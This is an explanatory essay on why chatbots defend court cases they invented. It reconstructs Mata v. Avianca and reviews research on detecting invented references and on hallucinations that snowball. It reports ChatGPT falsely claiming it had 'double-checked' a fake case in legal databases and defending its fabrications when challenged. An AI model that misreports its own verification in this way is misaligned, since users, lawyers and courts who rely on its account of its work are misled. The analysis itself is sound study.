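# Why a Language Model Defends Court Cases It Invented, and Whether the Model or the Application Is at Fault

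## What the language model does and what the application does

A user asks a chatbot whether a court case it cited is real. The chatbot replies that it has double-checked and found the case in a legal database, but the case does not exist and the chatbot never checked.

ChatGPT gave a New York lawyer almost exactly this reply in 2023, about an invented decision named *Varghese*. Such output is usually called hallucination, meaning false content that a chatbot presents as fact. Chatbots of this kind have two main parts. The language model is a trained network that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. The application is the program around it, which assembles the model's input, runs searches or other tools and displays the output. The model produces the sentence "I looked it up", although only the application can look anything up. Deciding which part is at fault is harder than it first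 seems, partly because the two may pass text back and forth several times before the user sees anything.

### From a question to an answer on the screen

Strictly speaking, a large language model is a mathematical function. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes it as taking a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returning a probability for each token that might come next, written $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. After "Once upon a time", for example, the word "there" gets a very high probability (*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, 2024). The function does nothing else, so Shanahan adds two loops to turn it into a chatbot. An inner loop draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the function again until the reply is complete. An outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies.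 Because the inner loop draws tokens at random, the same question can produce different answers.

Nothing described so far lets the system consult a law library. Shanahan gives the example of a system that is asked whether a nearby pot is full of water and cannot go and look. He is discussing when to speak of a machine's "beliefs", but the example applies fairly well to court cases. A system that can fetch web pages could look up a case, and the application gives it that ability.

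When the user types "Is that case real?", the application first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for one reply. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a "working memory" in its developer documentation page *Context windows*, and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training. The context usually begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the application supplies and the user normally does not see. In a worked example in Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens before the user has typed anything. The application then adds descriptions of any tools it offers, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation and the new question.

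A language model sees the earlier turns of a conversation only because they are sent to it again with each request. *Conversation state*, part of the documentation from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". In its example, the developer sends three lines of a knock-knock joke in one request, including the assistant's "Who's there?", which the developer typed in, and the model continues the joke. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, which saves the developer some work, but the earlier text still counts as input and is billed with every request.

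Now the model produces its reply, token by token. Part of what it writes may be a tool call, a request that the application is supposed to carry out. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the process into five steps:

1. The application sends the model a prompt along with a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a call, for instance to a tool named get_weather with the location "Paris".
3. The application runs its own code with that input.
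4. The application sends the result back to the model in a second request.
5. The model writes the answer the user will read, or else another call.

A legal chatbot could work the same way with a tool that takes a case name and searches a database. This is one form of retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. With *Web Search*, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the model issues the queries and gets back titles, web addresses and snippets from an index Amazon maintains. An application can also retrieve documents without a request from the model, before the model has written anything.

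Two details of this process matter for false claims of checking. The first is that OpenAI leaves it to the model by default whether to call a tool, though a developer can change one setting to require or forbid calls. A user may therefore ask for a check in an application that has a search tool and get an answer without any search having been run. The second is that the model receives whatever the developer's code returns, whether or not it is correct. OpenAI's own sample program has a horoscope tool that looks nothing up and returns the same sentence about befriending a baby otter next Tuesday for every star sign. A model that passes this on as today's horoscope has reported the tool's result faithfully. Similarly, if a case-search tool returned a case that does not exist, "I searched and found it" would be accurate, but the user would still have a fake case.

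A real search with OpenAI's web search tool appears in the output as an item separate from the message text. This item shows whether the model searched, opened a page or searched within a page. The sentence "I have checked" is ordinary message text and does not trigger a search. Whether the user can see the difference depends on what the application displays.

The last step is displaying the model's text. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, the model marks a citation with a source ID such as "turn0file1", and the application finds the marker, matches the ID to a document and turns it into a link. OpenAI advises developers to validate citations before showing them. Its sample code for extracting the markers checks only that an ID has the right format (letters, digits, hyphens, underscores), so an invented ID would pass this stage, and the application would have to catch it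 when looking for the matching document. A court citation written in plain prose has no marker, so the application shows it like any other text unless the developer has built a separate check.

### The assistant character and its missing memories

The continuation sounds like a diligent research assistant because of further training, called post-training. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model first learns to predict text in general, which enables it to play many different characters, and developers then teach it to play one in particular, a helpful and honest "AI Assistant". They do this with curated example conversations, rewards based on human feedback, and other methods.

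The application used to determine more of the character that the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave a two-step recipe for a dialogue agent: put the model in a turn-taking system, then give it an opening prompt that sets the scene as in a play, with some sample dialogue. Whoever wrote that prompt created the character. Post-training now builds much of the character into the network, although a system prompt can still adjust it. This makes it harder to attribute a confident tone to either the model or the application.

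*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that talking to an AI assistant is something like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing, though it leaves open how complete this account is. If the account is roughly right, a model could falsely report having checked a case without any plan to deceive. A careful assistant, asked whether a case is real, would have checked, so the model writes that the assistant checked. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (May 2023), the software developer Simon Willison offered a simpler version of this explanation. People asked "are you sure?" often answer that they double-checked, and he bet, without testing it, that the training data held huge numbers of such exchanges.

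Willison also wrote that ChatGPT could not double-check. That was a fair description of the product he was criticising, but many chatbot applications now come with search. This arguably makes the sentence "I double-checked in a database" more troublesome than it was. It is always false in a system without tools but sometimes true in one with a search tool, and users can't tell from the wording whether it is true.

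When a user asks "did you really look that up?", the model normally has no record of how it produced its earlier reply, beyond the text that remains in the context. If that text contains a citation and no trace of a search, the model has little besides the citation on which to base its answer.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, working text that comes before the answer and is often hidden from the user. Whether the model still has this text when the user later asks about it depends on the product, even between chatbots that look identical to the user. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, those released before GPT-5.6 do not receive the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 models do if it is available. The reasoning does not carry over when a developer switches to a different model family mid-conversation. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the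 context for its newer models (Claude Opus from version 4.5, for example) and removes it for older ones.

Applications can also remove text from the context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how to clear old tool results from a long conversation before the text reaches the model, and a related feature replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Both are sensible ways to save space, but a search that really happened may be missing from the context by the time the user asks about it. The model could then deny the search or misdescribe what it found. Such a false statement would be due at least as much to the application as to the model.

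*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) presents some evidence that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating the text, which models without post-training cannot do. It also cites earlier work in which some models identified their own writing out of context. But recognising a passage as its own doesn't mean a model can identify how it produced the passage, including whether it looked up the details or made them up.

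### Three kinds of false output

"I double-checked and found it" packs several errors together, and people tend to treat them as one.

A fabricated citation is a reference to a case or publication that does not exist. A model can write one without any documents in its context, because it can generate a plausible case name and volume number. Retrieval can also supply one if the search returns a web page that repeats somebody else's invented case. The citation looks the same to the user in both situations, but in the second the model has copied its source correctly.

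A false report of checking is a statement that a search, reading or verification took place when none did. A chatbot can cite a real decision and still falsely claim to have looked it up, and a better legal database would not make that claim true if nothing queried the database. The application may have offered no search tool, or the model may not have called the one it offered. The model may also have written a call that the application failed to run, and the application may have returned no error.

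A defence under questioning is a reply that upholds a fabricated citation or a false report after the user has challenged it. The model has an earlier statement to defend because the application put that statement back in the context. A model might well invent a case in one turn and withdraw it in the next, so a tendency to invent cases does not by itself explain why a model defends them. Its reply could also depend on the wording of the challenge, the system prompt, and which replies post-training rewarded when users expressed doubt.

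Anyone proposing a remedy has to specify which of these problems it is meant to fix. Adding a search tool might reduce invented cases without reducing false reports of checking, and it might even make those reports more believable.

### What it means to ask who is at fault

The question of fault has two readings, and they call for different evidence.

On the causal reading, the question is which component produced the false text. The literal answer is nearly always the model, because it generates the words of the reply. A more useful question is what would have happened if one part had been different. To find out, an investigator can keep the model and change the application, for example by adding a search tool or rewriting the system prompt, and then keep the original application and swap in another model. If the falsehood disappears in one of these trials and persists in the other, that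 is decent evidence about where it came from. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan's earlier paper, recommends something similar for questions about what such systems know, namely considering the underlying model separately from the system that contains it.

The falsehood may disappear both when the model is replaced and when the application is changed. Suppose a model tends to claim checks it has not made, and the application gives it no way to check. Replacing the model would remove the claim, while adding a working search and requiring the model to use it would make the claim true. The error needed both the model and the application, so the question of which one caused it may have no good answer.

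Under the accountability reading, the question is which people or companies should have prevented the false text and which should answer for it. In the 2023 sanctions decision that LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) covered, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys to ensure the accuracy of their filings." On that view, a lawyer answers for a fake case in a brief whichever layer of the software produced it. Willison was less willing to hold only the user responsible. Every ChatGPT page displayed a warning about inaccurate information, but in his experience users do not read warnings, and he asked what reason a company could have for shipping a model that makes such claims. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that "hallucination" is a misleading and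 potentially damaging word for what chatbots do.

Identifying whether the model or the application caused an error may not settle who is responsible for it. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so a finding that the application caused an error would tell its engineers what to repair without moving responsibility to another company. For a legal research firm that builds its product on another company's model, the same finding could decide which company is responsible. Accountability also depends partly on things outside the software. The lawyer in the 2023 case had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine", according to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). Swapping models in and out could not settle whether he should have known better or whether OpenAI should have made it clearer that ChatGPT was not one.

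## Mata v. Avianca, 2023: a chatbot says it has checked

Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued the airline, Avianca, in February 2022. In January 2023, Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, and a bankruptcy filing puts lawsuits against a company on hold. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who did the research, therefore tried to argue that the bankruptcy had also paused (or "tolled") the deadline.

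Schwartz had practised for about 30 years but, by his own account, only in state courts. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal decisions. He had heard about ChatGPT from articles and his college-aged children, and decided to try it.

### Six decisions on request

Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, quoted several of Schwartz's prompts from the chat history. The first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT replied in general terms, citing no cases, that the answer depends on the law of the country where the passenger sues, then concluded that bankruptcy does toll the deadline. Schwartz followed up with "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them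 up."

None of these prompts asked whether such cases existed. The judge seems to have noticed this. In the reporter Matthew Russell Lee's live notes from the sanctions hearing (*Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*), Castel asks whether Schwartz wanted an objective view or only cases for his own side. The distinction matters more with a language model than with a law library. Searching a library for a supporting case turns up nothing if there is none, but asking a model for one makes a supporting case the likely continuation, whatever the law is.

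Schwartz also asked ChatGPT for the opinions themselves. According to the declaration he filed on June 6, quoted at length in Reason's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, ChatGPT responded each time with text labeled a "brief excerpt" that included a caption, legal analysis and further citations. He assumed that the program was picking out the passages relevant to him. The label "excerpt" was arguably already a false claim, since it implies that a longer document exists.

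Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, which went to the court on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. In April Judge Castel ordered copies of nine decisions. Schwartz found two on Fastcase, could not find a third anywhere, and went back to ChatGPT for the remaining six, none of which exists: *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, *Shaboon v. Egyptair*, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*, *Estate of Durden v. KLM* and *Miller v. United Airlines*. Willison recognized the first five attachments as scanned screenshots of ChatGPT because the down arrow from its interface was still visible. In June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

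### What Varghese was made of

The *Varghese* decision was supposedly from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the American South. Castel asked that court's clerk to look for it, and the clerk found that no party named Varghese (or Vargese) had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Many of the details in the opinion were real, however.

A citation such as 925 F.3d 1339 refers to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of the federal appeals courts. Anyone with the volume can look at that page. The table lists some of what Castel found when he traced the parts of the opinion.

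| Part of *Varghese* | As ChatGPT gave it | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | Three real judges, but Higginbotham sits on the Fifth Circuit |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Page in the Federal Reporter | 925 F.3d 1339 | *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts at page 1291 |
| Precedent | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |
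| Precedent | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*; the real *Zicherman* is at 516 U.S. 217 |
| Precedent | *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 | *In re 652 West 160th LLC*; the real *BDC 56* is at 330 F.3d 111 |
| Precedent | *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tsui Yuan Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | The real case, correctly cited, but without the words that *Varghese* quotes from it |

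The citation numbers in *Varghese* fit real cases much better than random numbers would. The opinion relies on six precedents that do not exist as cited. For five of them, Castel gives the date of the real case printed at the cited location, and ChatGPT's year matches in all five. The court also matches in four of the six. *Zicherman* and *BDC 56* are the names of real decisions, cited with the correct volume numbers (516 and 330) but the wrong series of books. A lawyer who checked only whether volume 738 could plausibly hold an Eleventh Circuit decision from 1984 would have found nothing wrong.

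The story in the *Varghese* opinion is far less convincing than its numbers. It begins with a claim for the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding in Bangkok because the airline had overbooked. He files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later described as being in another. The text ends without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". *Petersen* cites itself as precedent. *Miller* refers to a United Airlines bankruptcy filing in December 1992, but Castel found no public record of one. It also lists a lawyer named Alberto R. Gonzales, which is the name of a former Attorney General.

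This is roughly what to expect from a system that writes one token at a time and was trained on a lot of legal text. Short stretches, such as a docket number or a citation with its year, follow patterns that appear in thousands of real documents. Keeping a plaintiff consistently alive or dead over several pages is harder to get from local patterns, at least for a model of that period. Schwartz's quoted prompts contain no judges' names or volume numbers. Unless he supplied them elsewhere, the model must have drawn the ones in the composite from its training, because the application almost certainly had no documents to give it, as the product's history will show.

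### Three questions and a disputed date

On May 25 Schwartz filed an affidavit with smartphone screenshots of a further exchange. Reason's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023), a post from the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, transcribed them. Schwartz typed "Is varghese a real case", and ChatGPT replied that it was and gave the full citation. When he asked "What is your source", ChatGPT apologised "for the confusion earlier" and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. Finally, he asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT replied that they were real and could be found in the same two databases.

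The chatbot defends its cases in all three replies, but only the second contains an explicit false claim to have checked. Schwartz had asked for a source at that point, not a check. The reply gave no source, only two places where a lawyer could expect to find any federal appeals decision. Its apology for earlier confusion is also strange, because the screenshots show no confusion, just a plain "yes" one message before. The screenshots are excerpts, so the chatbot may have been apologising for something earlier in the conversation, but the apology could equally be a stock opening.

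The fake citation was almost certainly still in the model's context when Schwartz asked about it, either because he had returned to an old conversation or because he had pasted it in. His question as transcribed contains only one word of the case name, "varghese", but the first reply gives both parties, the volume, the page, the court and the year, all matching the earlier invention. A model would be very unlikely to produce the same fake citation twice from that word alone.

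In his affidavit, Schwartz gave no date for this exchange. He wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which Castel read as a claim that the chatbot had misled him into trusting the cases before he filed them. In his June 6 declaration, Schwartz said instead that he had asked only after the judge's order of May 4, which required LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him. By then, Schwartz said, he "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real, and the answer only confirmed his suspicion of ChatGPT. Castel called these explanations "shifting and contradictory" and counted them as evidence of bad faith.

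The hearing did not entirely clear this up. In their New York Times report, *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, Weiser and Schweber (2023) quote Schwartz telling the judge, "I continued to be duped by ChatGPT." In Lee's notes, Schwartz's lawyer argues that ChatGPT "doubled down and kept lying to him" when Schwartz went back to it. These remarks sound like the May 25 version, but both could refer to April, when Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies of the opinions and got more invented text.

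If the June declaration is right, the chatbot's false claim to have checked, the most famous sentence of the case, misled nobody. Schwartz already doubted it, and the fake cases had been before the court for two months. He had been misled by the excerpts and by his belief about what kind of program had produced them. If the earlier version is right, the false claim helped put fake cases before a judge. Castel did not have to decide which version was true, because either way Schwartz had told the court two different things.

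### A flaw in the "search aspects"

ChatGPT almost certainly had no search function when Schwartz used it, but after reading the May 4 order he concluded that there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects of the ChatGPT program".

Castel did not say which version of ChatGPT Schwartz had used. Schwartz must have researched the brief with the invented cases on the older version, because the brief was filed on March 1, 2023, and OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in the middle of that month, as Weiser and Schweber mention. An undated OpenAI help page describes the older ChatGPT as fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 and "not connected to the internet".

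The three questions are harder to date. According to the June account, Schwartz asked them between May 4 and May 24, the day he signed the affidavit. OpenAI announced web browsing for ChatGPT on May 12, but according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023), it was an optional beta feature that paying subscribers had to turn on in the settings. Nothing in Schwartz's filings suggests that he turned it on, and even with browsing, ChatGPT would have had little access to Westlaw without a Westlaw subscription. ChatGPT very probably didn't double-check anything, though the dates alone don't rule it out.

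### Why "I double-checked" is a likely thing to write

Suppose, then, that there was no search. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the context and on the reply so far:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $c$ is the context and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the reply. A check can affect the right-hand side only by adding something to $c$, such as a search result. Without a search tool, $c$ is the same whether Westlaw has the case or not, so the probability of "upon double-checking, I found" is the same too. (What the model learned in training can still make a real case look different from an invented one. Whether models can use that difference to recognise their own inventions is a separate question.)

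That explains why the sentence could appear without a check. Why it was likely takes a bit more.

Willison guesses that the training data is full of people answering doubts by saying they have checked. Most of them had presumably checked something first, but they did it in a filing cabinet or a database, and only their statement about it ended up in the email or forum post. A model trained on such posts gets many examples of people saying they checked, without any examples of the checking itself.

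By the time Schwartz asked for a source, the context contained the invented citation and a reply affirming that the case was real. People usually don't reverse a claim they made one message earlier without new information, and "What is your source" supplies none. The earlier text therefore makes a reply that agrees with it more likely.

The order in which the model wrote its reply also mattered. Once it had written "Upon double-checking, I found that the case", it had to complete the sentence with a finding. "Does indeed exist" and "does not exist" would both have been grammatical, but the second would have contradicted the previous message. Although no check had taken place, the model could not go back and delete "upon double-checking", because a model of this kind writes its text in order and cannot revise it.

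The careful assistant character described earlier, who would have looked the case up, pushes the same way.

The parts of this explanation are sound, but nobody tested it on Schwartz's conversation, and there is some evidence that it is incomplete. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, presented the opposite behaviour as a selling point. "You can say 'Are you sure?' and it will say 'Okay, maybe not,'" she told MIT Technology Review (2022). If the model were only imitating human dialogue, it should have said "yes, I double-checked" there as well. Post-training had apparently taught it to back down at least some of the time. The second answer Schwartz received seems to combine the two habits, since it begins with an apology, as if the chatbot were about to withdraw the claim, and then repeats the claim.

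Willison's own attempts support this. On May 27, 2023, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it produced a realistic fake. At other times it apologised and wrote that it "couldn't find any information or details about the case". He reported no counts, and OpenAI may have changed the product since March, so this is weak evidence about how often each answer came up, but it shows that the same prompt could produce either. The second answer is better for the user, but it also describes a search that did not happen. People rarely complain about this false report because its conclusion is correct.

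### The role-play account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds would describe the chatbot's claim that it had double-checked as a line spoken in character. They illustrate their view with the game of Twenty Questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and answers with that object in mind. A chatbot can play without picking an object, by producing answers that fit the ones it has already given. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that is equally consistent with its earlier answers.

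On this view, asking whether ChatGPT was lying about *Varghese* is a little like asking which object it had been thinking of. The paper distinguishes three ways a chatbot can give false information. It can make something up, it can play a truthful character but have learned wrong information in training (saying something false "in good faith"), or it can play a character who deceives. The double-checking sentence looks like the first, because nothing suggests that the training data contained a false record of somebody looking up *Varghese*, and none of the known prompts asked for a dishonest assistant.

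One objection to the role-play account is that it explains too much. A careful assistant would have checked the case but would also admit that it has no database, so role-play would have explained "I cannot look cases up" just as easily. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it means the account can't predict a particular answer until somebody specifies the character in more detail than "careful" or "helpful". But the account does predict variation. If several characters fit the conversation so far, regenerating the reply to "What is your source" many times should produce some confirmations and some withdrawals. Willison's mixed results on a related prompt fit this prediction, though a model with no characters, only competing patterns of phrasing, could produce the same mixture.

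Saying that the chatbot "was only playing a part" may also sound like an excuse. Shanahan and his co-authors anticipate this objection, and point out that someone whom a chatbot has tricked into sending real money will take little comfort from learning that it was playing a role. Schwartz's opponents, who spent time and money looking for *Varghese*, could say much the same.

### Is it bullshit?

In the June declaration, Schwartz described ChatGPT as answering prompts "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". A year later, *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) developed nearly the same claim into a philosophical theory. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true.

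"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech produced without concern for truth, whether or not the speaker means to mislead anyone. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. The paper argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, since the system's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a human wrote it. The case for hard bullshit is more tentative because it depends on whether a chatbot can have intentions in any relevant sense. The argument covers ChatGPT's true statements as well as its false ones, so a correct citation would come from the same indifference to truth as *Varghese*.

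Frankfurt's theory of bullshit fits the false report of checking better than it fits the fake citation. His bullshitter may get the facts right or wrong, but he always misrepresents what he is doing. "Upon double-checking" misrepresents how ChatGPT produced its answer, and would do so even if *Varghese* were a real case. The theory fits less well on motive. A student who bluffs through an exam is hiding that he hasn't read the book, but it is at least unclear that ChatGPT had anything to hide.

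"Without concern for truth" is also open to dispute. According to OpenAI's help page, training used human demonstrations and comparisons between answers to steer the model towards desired behaviour. If the people comparing answers preferred accurate ones, the training was not indifferent to truth, although it could reward only the accuracy they could notice. A rater with no law library may have scored a made-up citation that looked right as highly as a real one. And if a model's internal workings register that a case name is unfamiliar, its degree of indifference can be measured. Hicks and his colleagues could fairly reply that a signal which does not change the answer is not much of a concern for truth, but that makes their claim depend on the model and the question.

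For finding the fault, the bigger limitation of "bullshit" is that it does not distinguish between the answers ChatGPT might have given. Murati's "Okay, maybe not" could be just as indifferent to truth as "does indeed exist", since a chatbot that withdraws every claim under pressure would withdraw real cases too. The word describes how the output relates to the facts, so somebody repairing the product would still have to find out why ChatGPT gave one answer and not the other.

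### What Schwartz took the program to be

Fortune (2023) reported that Schwartz said he believed the website was getting its cases "from some source I did not have access to". So when he could not find *Varghese* elsewhere, he could take this as a sign that ChatGPT had access to cases his own tools lacked. "Maybe it's unpublished," he told the judge. "Maybe access is difficult to get."

The product encouraged this. Schwartz typed requests into a box, as he would with any legal database, and got back case names with citations. In the chat history that Weiser and Schweber describe, ChatGPT opens replies with "sure" and "certainly!" and ends one with "I hope that helps!", as a clerk who had just fetched a file might. The interface did not distinguish retrieved text from text the model had composed, because in that version the model composed everything.

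Schwartz's lawyer told the court that there were no disclaimers, but other descriptions of the product contradict this. Mashable's *The ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong* quoted a warning on the early prompt page that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect information", and the footer that Willison thought users ignored was there by May 2023. But these warnings would not have corrected Schwartz's mistake. Search engines also return inaccurate information sometimes, so a user could believe the footer and still think that ChatGPT searched. The statement that ChatGPT was not connected to the internet was on a help page. A later OpenAI help page lists fabricated citations among the errors to expect, which would have been much more useful to a lawyer.

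A misleading interface can explain the first filing much better than it explains the affidavit of April 25. Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that until May 4 he could not imagine the cases were invented, because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, understood that the court could not find the cases, and failed to find *Varghese* himself.

The model produced both the invented opinion and the sentence about double-checking, and the application gave it no means of checking. Nobody replayed the conversation with a different model or a different application, so their contributions remain hard to separate. But the application could detect whether it had run a search. Without any change to the model, it could have displayed a line under the second reply stating that it had not run one, which would have contradicted "upon double-checking."

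## Can a model recognise references it invented?

Even without a search tool, a model may respond differently to a real reference than to an invented one, because only the real one is likely to have appeared in its training text. If so, a model that confirms a reference it invented could have given a better answer from its training alone.

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can recognise computer science books and articles that they invented. Invented titles are easy to identify because published titles rarely change and nearly all appear on the web.

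### Asking for the authors three times

The researchers picked 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for every title in quotation marks and labelled a title as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's labels matched the Bing labels on at least 99.

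GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) 59.6% and the older GPT-3 73.6%. Three versions of Meta's Llama 2 invented between 66.2% and 76.7%. These models date from 2023, so the rates are mainly of historical interest now.

Next, the researchers asked each model about the titles it had generated. They used three versions of a direct query, which asks whether a reference exists. The first asked only that question, the second added that a language model or assistant had produced the reference, and the third also showed other references for comparison. They collected ten answers to each version, and the score was the fraction that contained "yes".

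An indirect query asks who wrote the work. The researchers asked this in three separate sessions, had the same model rate how far each pair of author lists overlapped, and averaged the ratings. If $o_{ij}$ is the overlap between lists $i$ and $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

$$S = \frac{o_{12} + o_{13} + o_{23}}{3}$$

An answer with no author list counted as zero overlap. The idea of comparing answers comes from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses can easily both say yes to "Was he holding a gun?", but they are unlikely to invent the same detailed description of the gun.

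The table uses three titles from the paper as examples. The paper gives only GPT-4's score for the cryptography textbook, so the names in that row are the book's actual authors. In the last row, I assume the third list shares no names with the other two.

| Title | Author lists in three sessions | Overlaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (real) | Katz, Lindell, every time | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
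| *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey* | Gelles, Moitra, Sahai; then Rao, Yehudayoff; then Braverman, Garg, Pankratov, Weinstein | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* (invented) | Tukey; then Tukey; then somebody else | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

Any of the lists in the second row would look credible by itself, so the problem only shows when someone compares them.

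### How well the questions worked

Agrawal and his colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For GPT-4, the indirect query reached 0.878 and the plainest direct query 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, the indirect query did better than every direct query. Combining both kinds gave the best result for every model, but no method worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

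The paper also lists the indirect scores for random samples of 30 titles. For GPT-4, 26 of the invented titles scored exactly 0, while 19 of the real ones scored exactly 1 and only two scored 0.

In one exception, GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the model was making the same sensible guess each time. Real titles could also score low, because a model can recall an obscure title without recalling who wrote it. Eight of the 30 real titles in ChatGPT's sample scored 0.

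Lawyers could adapt the method by asking the model, in separate sessions, which court decided a case or what happened to the plaintiff. This would probably work poorly on a citation like the fake *Zicherman*, which gave a real decision's name but the wrong book, because the model might describe the real decision consistently.

Agrawal and colleagues found that a model's answers vary more for invented titles than for real ones. They conclude that a model can in a sense "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that the trouble may therefore lie more in how the text is generated than in what the model learned. Saying that the model "knows" seems a little generous, because a single conversation doesn't reveal this variation to anyone. (Finding out whether the network also contains an internal signal of familiarity would take experiments that look inside it.) To use the variation, somebody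 has to open several sessions and compare the results, which is a job for the application. An application could therefore have caught many invented references without any database, though the researchers call their method "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

Plain direct queries worked well for Agrawal's team, but when Schwartz asked "Is varghese a real case", ChatGPT got it wrong. This may be partly because Schwartz was probably using the older model, which was worse at direct questions. Agrawal's team also asked in new sessions, whereas Schwartz almost certainly asked in a conversation that already contained the fake case.

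### Defending a wrong first answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied how a wrong statement affects the text that follows it. They wrote 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They chose questions for which a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it, such as an incorrect factorisation of the number.

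ChatGPT answered only 39.87% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Both justified every wrong answer. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. It also answered that a New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale as that senator.

The researchers then took the false claims out of these justifications and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. When asked separately about Hale, GPT-4 answered that he went to Bowdoin. Zhang and her colleagues call this pattern snowballing because the model commits to an early mistake and then makes others it would otherwise have avoided.

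"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" attributes these errors to the model giving its answer before its reasoning. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. Testing whether a large number is prime takes many steps, but the network can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. The first word is therefore little better than a guess, yet the rest of the reply has to support it, much as "Upon double-checking, I found that the case" had to be followed by a finding.

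Having the model reason before it answers should reduce errors if the explanation is right, and it did. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. But snowballing persisted. In about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made at least one claim that it would reject in a new session. Sampling tokens more randomly made little difference.

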